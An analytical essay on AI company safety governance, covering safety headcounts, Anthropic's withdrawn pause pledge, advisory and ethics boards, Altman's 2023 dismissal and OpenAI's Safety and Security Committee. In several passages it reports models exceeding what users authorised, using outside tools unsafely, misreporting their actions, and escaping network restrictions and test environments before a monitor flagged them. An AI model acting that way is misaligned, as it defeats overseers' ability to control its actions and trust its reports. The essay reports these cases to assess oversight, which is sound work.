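A Bloomberg Opinion columnist ran into this difficulty in 2026 when she asked the leading developers how many people worked on safety and they declined to tell her. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up at most about 3.4% of their staff.

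Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing work related to safety. It defined safety broadly, to include security, aligning models with human values, and preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also counted some people who are not ordinary employees, such as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in "bug bounty" schemes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. These choices raise the count. But the search must have missed some people, because many researchers have a title like "member of technical staff" and say little online about what they do.

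Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said all its key teams worked on safety as part of their jobs, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not respond.

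The companies may well be right that the count is too low. Even if the true number were three times as high, the share would be only about 10%, although nobody knows what share would be enough. The columnist says that about a dozen people, at a company of some 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding for which DeepMind's chief executive won a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to show that celebrated projects can be small, but it also suggests that a small group can achieve a great deal if the company gives it what it needs. A headcount in early 2024 would have included the 25 or so people on Superalignment without showing that they lacked the chips they needed.

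The estimate is most useful as a check on impressions. Safety staff almost certainly don't make up a quarter of these companies' employees, though someone who follows the companies' announcements could easily think so. The estimate is much less useful for ranking the companies, because it depends on how their staff describe themselves online. The companies could correct it by publishing their own counts and the definition of safety work they used.

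### Anthropic's reputation and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's most reassuring affiliation is with its founders. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 as a developer more focused on safety. Dario Amodei is chief executive, so the usual worry that a safety hire has a reputation but no authority does not apply to him. But he may not use that authority as his reputation suggests. A founder who also has to raise money and keep up with rivals may come to see each compromise as necessary to keep a careful company competitive, and outsiders who trusted him because of his past views may not notice how far he has moved from them.

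Anthropic's closest equivalent to the 20% pledge was a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to stop developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stops to put safeguards in place while others carry on without them, the world may end up less safe. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

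The explanation is reasonable but limited. If the most careful company drops out, others will set the pace, and a promise the company no longer intends to keep would mislead people more than an open withdrawal does. The explanation is also consistent with Anthropic's leaders urging AI companies in September 2026 to slow down together, which would avoid the problem of pausing alone.

Still, the promise was reassuring because it did not depend on what rivals did. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that competition would be fierce by the time a pause became necessary, and Anthropic removed the commitment before it had led to a pause. People who joined, praised or trusted the company because of the promise got less than they had reason to expect. The *MisAnthropic* statement charges that Anthropic weakens its safety pledges, and that is true of this one, whatever the company's motives.

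Anthropic was more open than OpenAI was about Superalignment, because it changed a written policy in public and gave a reason. OpenAI left its pledge in place, and outsiders learned only from anonymous sources that the team had not received the promised chips. Openness limits safety-washing because people who read the new policy can revise their opinion of the company, but it does not help those who remember only that Anthropic once promised to pause.

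Anthropic responded to Glass.ai's staffing count by saying that safety is spread throughout the company, which is almost the same defence OpenAI gave for its merger. Anyone who distrusts this answer from one company should ask the other for the same evidence.

### Whether researchers should stay away

Some critics conclude that people who worry about AI should refuse to work for the companies building it. When a respected researcher joins, the company immediately benefits from her reputation, while her effect on its decisions is uncertain and may fade. Much of her work will also make its products easier to sell, and her salary and shares give her reasons to think well of her employer. If enough researchers refused, the companies would find it harder to present themselves as responsible, and legislators might stop waiting for them to regulate themselves. Holly Elmore makes a similar objection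 to Anthropic's promise of safety.

Researchers who take such jobs usually reply that the company will build its models with or without them, and that if they refuse, it will hire people who care less about safety. Only insiders can study a model while the company is still training it or object in meetings about launching it. When things go badly, they can also tell the public, as Leike did when he disclosed that Superalignment was short of chips.

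The argument that someone else would take the job does not by itself settle whether a safety researcher should accept it. If an equally good candidate would replace her, refusing does the company little harm, but accepting also changes little. If she is hard to replace, she has more influence, but her name is also more valuable to the company. Much therefore depends on how the authority of the post compares with her fame. An unknown engineer who designs a test that a model must pass before release may have a lot of influence and gives the company almost no cover. A celebrated scientist who is hired to think about the distant future and never sees a launch schedule may have little influence and gives the company a lot of cover, so the case for refusing is strong for him but weak for the engineer.

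The Superalignment team is partial evidence for both sides. Sutskever and Leike were about as well known as anyone in the field, and their names made OpenAI's promise more believable. If Kahn's sources are right, they did not get the promised compute despite their reputations. But the team published research, and its leaders' departures served as a public warning. Leike evidently did not conclude that researchers should avoid AI companies altogether, because he joined Anthropic later that month. His name has lent credibility to Anthropic's safety work since then.

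### GPT-6.1 Astra and other delayed releases

If safety staff change decisions from inside, they should have held back some releases that would otherwise have gone ahead. Such cases seem uncommon. Former employees told the Bloomberg columnist that they had rarely seen companies hold models back over safety. The clearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. OpenAI cancelled the launch on 28 September after internal tests.

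GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, but worse at staying within what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's safety team. In some tests the model carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, though the reports did not identify the evaluations. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI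 said it would investigate the cause and keep working on the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

This is evidence for the case for working inside the company. Safety tests found a problem, and the company gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, while it was preparing to go public. It is also evidence against the more pessimistic predictions about the July merger, because Jain's group was part of the research organisation by then and its findings still influenced the launch decision.

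The reports do not establish what OpenAI's management wanted, so it is unclear how much the case proves. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a bad product, and a business customer might cancel a contract over it. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month. It was still answering questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had just joined calls for a slower pace of development. On 20 September another of its models had got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, then halted most work with its most capable models. Executives may therefore have needed little persuading. The decision would be stronger evidence of safety staff's authority if they had stopped a model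 that management was eager to release.

OpenAI made a different choice about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in early September after rating its cybersecurity abilities "critical". It gave that rating because the model could find new security holes and exploit them without human help. The company restricted what the public version would do in cybersecurity. The safety work therefore seems to have changed what OpenAI released, though nothing published indicates whether any safety staff wanted the company to hold the model back.

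Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the market leader, so the delay was probably expensive for Anthropic. The decision is good evidence that the founders were willing to bear a cost for safety when the company was small. It does not show that an employee could have made them do so, and they made it before Anthropic had a product on sale and had to compete for customers.

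## Advisory councils and ethics boards that cannot decide

A researcher who would rather not work for an AI company can still advise one. Members of an advisory council usually meet a few times a year and keep their university jobs, so they depend less on the company than its employees do. The company can announce its ties to several respected researchers at once, for much less than a research team costs. The members' influence depends on whether managers listen to them, or at least worry about what they might say in public.

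Companies give such groups many titles. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) use "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, including advisory councils, internal committees and the rare body whose decisions bind the company. They set out five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether these are binding, and the money, information and expertise it gets. They draw on a handful of past cases and do not measure which designs work best.

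### Where advice gets lost

Management normally picks the members, and it can avoid trouble by choosing eminent, independent people from the wrong field. If a company's next model is unusually good at designing viruses, a council of child psychologists will have little to say about the main danger, and people who see a list of professors may not notice. Schuett and colleagues also remark that a company can use the glamour of "celebrity" members for publicity. They argue that a board is more independent if it appoints its own future members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time.

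Members also need to know what the company is doing, but an outside board has only public information and whatever the company decides to share. The company may, intentionally or not, leave out bad news, send it late or bury it in a long document. Like a safety team that receives a finished model, a council that hears about a product just before launch can change little beyond the wording of a warning.

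If the company keeps the advice private, outsiders know only who is on the council. Suppose all six members tell the company not to release a product, and it releases the product anyway. People who remember the council's launch will probably assume that six experts examined the product and were satisfied. An advisory council is most misleading in this situation, even if the company never says anything untrue.

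Publishing a board's advice achieves less if the company can thank the members and then ignore it without explanation. If the company must answer each recommendation with reasons, reporters and legislators can check those reasons.

A council can also falsely reassure people inside the company. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work, and that this would be especially harmful if the board only has time for a quick check. An engineer might let an odd test result pass because she expects the experts to catch it, while the experts assume the engineers have already looked into it.

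### Google's council and Axon's drones

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times a year, but closed it about a week later. Two appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned Google to reverse them. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Petitioners accused her of hostility to transgender people. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter, which Schuett and colleagues describe as a protest against how Google had set up the council.

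The council brought Google more criticism than it deflected. But the petitions were about who sat on it, so if Google had replaced the two members, the council would have survived, still with no power to stop a product. Google had planned to publish a report summarising the council's discussions, which might have shown outsiders what the members thought. The council closed before anyone could find out whether Google would take its advice.

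Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, had an ethics board for three years. Axon's directors appointed the first members. The 11 members met officially twice a year, with other contact as needed, and published two annual reports. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, gave them staff support and drafted reports for them.

In June 2022 Axon announced plans to develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted its ethics board first, according to Schuett and colleagues, and nine of the 11 members resigned. One of them was Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI and later led its AGI Readiness team. The nine wrote in a public statement that, before the announcement, they had pleaded with the company to pull back. Axon put the drone project on hold as the resignations became public. Later that year it announced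 a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

The board's annual reports may well have been good, but they did not guarantee that Axon would consult the board about its most contentious plan, to put armed drones in schools. Anyone the board had reassured on that point was mistaken. The resignations made this clear within days, and the company retreated. It is hard to say how much the members contributed to the retreat, because the plan would have caused an outcry without them. Axon's new council has a limited remit, so the company evidently did not conclude that it should give outsiders more authority.

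### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI set up a council in October 2025 to advise it on how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, among them a researcher on teenagers' use of social media, a cognitive neuroscientist and a former paediatrician. They attend regular check-ins and meetings. OpenAI was open about the limits of their role, writing that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and nothing in the document suggested that the council could stop a product.

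OpenAI says it had already consulted some of the members informally while developing parental controls for ChatGPT. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, and that their comments changed the tone of those messages. If this account is accurate, the members had influence, though on a matter where they and the company wanted much the same thing.

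OpenAI and its wellbeing council disagreed over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman had floated the idea in the month OpenAI announced the council, saying the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", and the council argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks.

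OpenAI had planned to release the feature at the start of 2026 but was still preparing it when the newspaper published its story. A spokesperson said the feature would hold lewd conversations in text but would not generate explicit images, audio or video. The council may have contributed to the delay or to these limits. But The Decoder also reported that OpenAI was struggling with errors in its age-detection system, which would have been a reason to wait regardless of what the psychologists thought.

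OpenAI can reasonably reply that it never promised to obey its advisers. Whether adults may read erotica is partly a question of personal freedom, on which experts in mental health have no special authority. The company also briefed the advisers before launch, while they still had time to object. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had said it would keep "sharing what comes out of this work", yet the public learned of the advisers' unanimous objection from a newspaper. Without that report, a parent who remembered the council's launch could have concluded that specialists in child development had approved adult mode.

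### The Mission Advisory Council and the nonprofit commission

Much less is public about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group. The letter says all three bodies had "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". It does not name the council's members or describe its powers, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a charter or membership list.

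In the letter, Korbak and colleagues assumed that every recipient understood how unusual the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had been. This suggests that three people who worked on safety at OpenAI thought the council was informed and worth writing to. That is slight evidence that the council has a real role, but it doesn't establish whether it can decide anything. The council currently does little to shield OpenAI from criticism, because outsiders can hardly be reassured by members they cannot name. If OpenAI starts citing the council in reply to critics, they should ask for the members' names and the council's written remit.

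A commission that OpenAI formed in 2025 is better documented. Its official task was to advise on the charitable work of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI's *Nonprofit commission advisors* introduced the members and their convener, Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties. One adviser, Robert Ross, later joined the well-being council. OpenAI was then trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control and needed officials to agree. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission might have more to do with winning public support for that plan than with philanthropy.

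The commission's report, published in July 2025, did not fit that suspicion well. Its members said the nonprofit should stay in control because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). OpenAI had chosen these advisers, supposedly to promote the opposite view, so the report is good evidence that they felt free to speak. But OpenAI had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so the advice did not reverse a decision, and the report is weak evidence that the members changed anything.

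### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an outside Oversight Board that can order it to restore or remove individual posts. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described it as the only ethics board in practice that could make binding decisions.

The board's structure protects its members from some kinds of pressure. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, so it cannot easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next year's budget, although all the money still comes from Meta. Meta also appoints the trustees. The trust finances a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of the board proposes new members.

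The board also makes recommendations about Meta's wider policies, which Meta is free to reject. Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on the board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that it has issued more than 200 decisions on posts and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part".

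That would be about 225 recommendations out of 300, which is impressive for advice that a company could ignore. But the figure is weak evidence of how much the advice changed. Suppose the board asks Meta to stop deleting a certain type of post, explain its deletions to users and publish its error rate. If Meta only adds the explanation, this might count as partial adoption. Meta may also have planned some of the changes already. Because the board publishes its work, an independent researcher could sort the recommendations by importance and look for signs of earlier planning, but nobody could do the same for OpenAI's well-being council.

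Critics of the board complain that its scope is too narrow, and that Meta has handed over conspicuous small decisions while keeping the large ones. The board has the final say on whether a particular post stays up, but Meta decides how its software ranks posts and how many moderators it employs, which affects far more people. A couple of hundred rulings is also a tiny number for platforms of that size. The board's defenders can answer that its published rulings set precedents and that its recommendations extend to Meta's general rules. They can also argue that a board with binding power over a few decisions is worth more than one that can only comment on many.

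Responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation and stronger self-governance by the industry, Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to go further. They propose independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company is living up to its stated values. Under their proposal, the company should not be able to withdraw the funding. Members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Each body needs a duty to act and a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change. It should distinguish binding decisions from advice, and the company should respond publicly to both. The body should also use standards that the company cannot change for convenience, like international human rights law.

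Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, so they have reason to think well of its design, though they call it "far from perfect" and accept that moderating posts differs from governing AI. The largest difference is timing. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post weeks later, usually with modest harm, but if a developer lets anyone download a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies after a ruling a month later. A comparable board for AI would have to judge confidential test results before a launch, then explain its decision without teaching readers how to misuse the model. It would also have to work quickly. The Oversight Board's rules require eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings, though only two days for remote ones. Yoshino and Lemos do not work out how their proposed bodies would meet these demands.

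### Which design choices would have mattered

| Body | Who chose the members | Contact with the company | What the public could read | Whether the company had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Four meetings a year planned | A summary of discussions, planned but never produced | No |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon's directors, at first | Two official meetings a year and contact between them | Two annual reports and the resignation statement | No |
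| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Regular check-ins and recurring meetings | OpenAI's description of its role; press reports of its objection | No |
| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | Not public | Not public | Nothing known | Not public |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A formation committee, at first | Case by case | Decisions and recommendations | Yes on individual posts, no on recommendations |

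Google's council needed a better way to choose its members. Schuett and colleagues say that the first appointments can determine whether a board survives, and that a formation committee with enough time and expertise will often be the best way to make them. Such a committee might have foreseen the objections or consulted employees first. That would probably have saved the council without giving it any influence.

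Axon's board lacked the right to review new products before the company announced them. More frequent meetings would not have helped if managers left the drones off the agenda. By their own account, the members did object beforehand, but a right of review would have given them time to examine the plan and obliged Axon to hear them out. Axon might still have gone ahead, and only a binding veto would have given the board grounds to stop it. Even with a veto, a board can sue over a breach of contract but cannot physically prevent a launch.

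The well-being council had relevant experts and heard about adult mode in time. Publishing its advice and requiring OpenAI to reply would have told parents more about what the experts thought and made OpenAI explain why it disagreed, but might not have changed the product. A simpler reform for the Mission Advisory Council would be to publish its charter and members, so that outsiders could ask the same questions about it as about the others. Meta's board already publishes its work and can bind the company, so its critics want a broader remit.

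Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse a board with binding powers because it would reduce their own. For the same reason, they regard such a board as a more credible commitment to safety. A company required to publish its board's advice and respond to it would give up less power. But a company using its board to deflect criticism would still dislike this requirement, because its own advisers could then embarrass it.

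### What advisers can do without a vote

The simplest defence of advisory bodies is that they supply knowledge companies lack. Software engineers may not know how a frightened parent will read an automatic warning about a child, and a psychologist can quickly tell them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training the month before had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes an independent group that will guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. Outside mathematicians are well suited to that job, and their presence would mislead only people who took it as a check on whether OpenAI should train or release the model.

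Managers may also speak more openly to people who cannot block them. A product manager might show an early draft to an adviser but hide it from a committee with a veto until it looked finished. Schuett and colleagues say internal boards find information more easily because their members know the company and its staff. Their example of an internal body with influence is Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. Relying on DeepMind's own description, they say the committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. Internal boards also have less protection, since senior managers can disband them and members may suffer for opposing those managers.

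When private advice fails, outside members can resign and explain why, and they can usually afford to do so better than employees can. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, so a member who attended both official meetings gave up about $15,000 a year by leaving. An AI researcher who resigns may lose a salary and shares worth many times that. The nine members who left Axon's board resigned together, which made it difficult to dismiss the protest as one person's grievance.

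Members who resign lose whatever access they had, and the company can replace them with people who are less likely to object, or with a council that sees fewer products. Members can also protest only about what they know. If an AI company used a risky new model internally without telling the public or its council, the members would not know they had a reason to resign.

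## Board seats and safety committees with formal power

Unlike Axon's advisers, who could only plead with the company and then resign, directors can vote. A majority of the board can normally dismiss the chief executive, and a few AI companies have gone further by giving a body outside management a specific power over safety. These arrangements come closest to genuine oversight, the ability to learn what a company is doing and to change or stop it against management's wishes.

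Directors and safety committees with formal power can still fail if they rely on managers for information. Suppose a safety committee of four directors must approve each new model. The members have other jobs and no full-time staff, and they get the test results from the managers who want to launch. If a manager leaves out one bad result, the committee may approve a model it would have refused, and its approval then makes the launch look safer than if there had been no committee. The manager may not intend to deceive anyone, and may think the result was a fluke and not worth the members' time.

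Even when committee members know about a problem, stopping a launch is hard. The company may have promised the model to customers, employees own shares that could lose value, and investors can refuse to put in more money. If senior managers resign in protest, the committee has nobody to replace them. Members may therefore save their veto for an emergency and let doubtful cases through. Whoever wrote the committee's powers can often rewrite them, so it matters who has to agree to a change.

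### The 2017 grant and Holden Karnofsky's seat

Long before OpenAI had a product to sell, it gave a board seat to Holden Karnofsky, who was known for worrying about AI. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He joined the board as part of a March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit laboratory. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It particularly wanted a chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

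The same document disclosed several conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made Karnofsky better informed than most outside directors, because he could hear about the research at home. They also gave him personal reasons to think well of the organisation he was supposed to oversee. Because Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties, readers could judge for themselves how independent he was.

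It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. It capped their returns and left the nonprofit in control. A safety-minded director would have wanted those terms, but the public record does not establish whether Karnofsky had any part in them. OpenAI certainly gained the public backing of a funder known for caution about AI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

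### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members and complete legal control of the business. Four voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They announced he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave almost no details. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

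More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Many signatories had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and they used it. They lost because nearly all the employees were prepared to leave, and the directors had given them no reason to side with the board. The threat to leave doesn't prove that the employees cared more about their shares than about safety. Some may have thought Altman was the better leader, and the directors' silence made that view easy to hold. Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic way to exercise oversight. A board with the power to delay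 a single product might have had smaller disputes with management earlier.

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. According to Toner, when Altman disliked a paper she had co-written on costly signals, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

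Bret Taylor, who had become chair, replied that OpenAI was disappointed to see her keep returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI did not publish. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct had not made dismissal necessary. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, also wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

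The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety processes cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. Later testimony gives Toner's account some support. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Courthouse News reported that Toner, in a recorded deposition, called the nonprofit's original mission "deeply related" to safety. A former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance all suggested in testimony on the same day that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI argued that he was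 mainly trying to undermine a competitor. That is a reason to be careful with the case he presented, though Murati was testifying about her own experience.

### A committee for safety

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after closing the Superalignment team. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he would have been overseeing work he was responsible for. The committee was to give its first recommendations after 90 days to the full board, on which he also sat.

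In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and it became a permanent oversight body with the authority to delay releases. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an interview by the Associated Press, reported that people saw Altman's departure as giving the committee more independence. The committee's four directors have a lot to cover part-time. Kolter said in the interview that its subjects ranged from weapons of mass destruction to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

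The new committee was clearly better than the old one, but OpenAI's board could still have abolished it or put Altman back on it at any meeting. This changed when OpenAI needed the consent of two state governments.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI wanted a corporate structure that would let it raise money more easily, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could object. The restructuring grew out of the 2023 crisis, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the business would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have worked separately on philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, recalled.

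Ten former OpenAI employees asked two state attorneys general in April 2025 to block the company's for-profit conversion. Page Hedley, one of the former employees, told the Associated Press that under the new structure nobody would be left who could tell the company's leaders "this is not OK". ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* also reported OpenAI's response that a thriving business would strengthen the nonprofit and help it achieve its mission. OpenAI then gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and reached agreements with the two states in October 2025.

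The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed contract, leaves the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It places the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) under the Foundation and requires a further contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

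Another paragraph suspends the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires of its directors. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. A director who allowed the release of a dangerous model to protect the share price would therefore break the company's charter, though her motive would be difficult to prove.

Delaware obtained similar terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they include the committee's power to stop a release. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, including the committee's chair. When the agreements took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both boards, so the company was overseen almost entirely by its own directors.

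Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had. But that authority is now harder to take away, because OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's consent, and either party can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than a promise on a website, although OpenAI signed under pressure from officials who could have obstructed a deal it badly wanted.

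Some of the protections are weaker than they appear. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the state has no express right to refuse the change. The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. If management keeps a test result from the board, as Toner says happened with more basic facts, this clause gives the chair no right to it, and he would have to know enough to ask for it.

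The agreement is also clearer about releases than about earlier stages. The Hugging Face attack began during testing of an unreleased OpenAI model. The committee oversees "model development" and can require mitigation, so it may well have the authority to halt a training run or an internal test, but the agreement does not say so explicitly. The contract between the Foundation and the company could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

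The Foundation also has money at stake. Its share of about 26% was worth some $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If the committee stopped a major launch and the company lost 1% of its value, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion. A conscientious director would ignore this, as the rules require, but might find that easier if fewer of her colleagues also sat on the company's board.

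Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions that ensure "safety will be prioritized". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

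### Two requested delays

Within days of the agreements, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt or restrict a release. He declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its work, so outsiders had no way to check whether Weissman was right.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

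Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has influence, and it answers Weissman's claim as he stated it. It also fits the idea that a veto can work without a formal refusal, since most of the delays Kolter described came from questions. But he did not identify the models or the reasons, at least in the testimony quoted, and a two-day delay to finish paperwork would mean much less than a two-month delay to retrain a model. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that it asked for nothing they minded giving. OpenAI could help outsiders distinguish between these possibilities by publishing how long each delay lasted and what changed, and it could do so without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

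Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. In September 2026 he was one of five people who reviewed OpenAI's compliance for Not For Private Gain. They found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. They also cited Taylor's testimony at the trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization".

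The reviewers had opposed the restructuring. They saw only public information, so the committee may have help they do not know about. They still judged OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on giving the Foundation enough resources. They could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier times OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. If nobody had, the committee's power to demand safeguards was useless when it might have prevented the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of what happened.

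The reviewers objected to the written standards too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The framework also set out no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger. OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level, but rated GPT-6 Astra critical without having done so. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework and was slowing its training in the meantime. Without written standards, part-time directors have to judge improvised safeguards one by one, and they have nothing to cite if managers say the safeguards are adequate.

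### Paul Christiano joins the board

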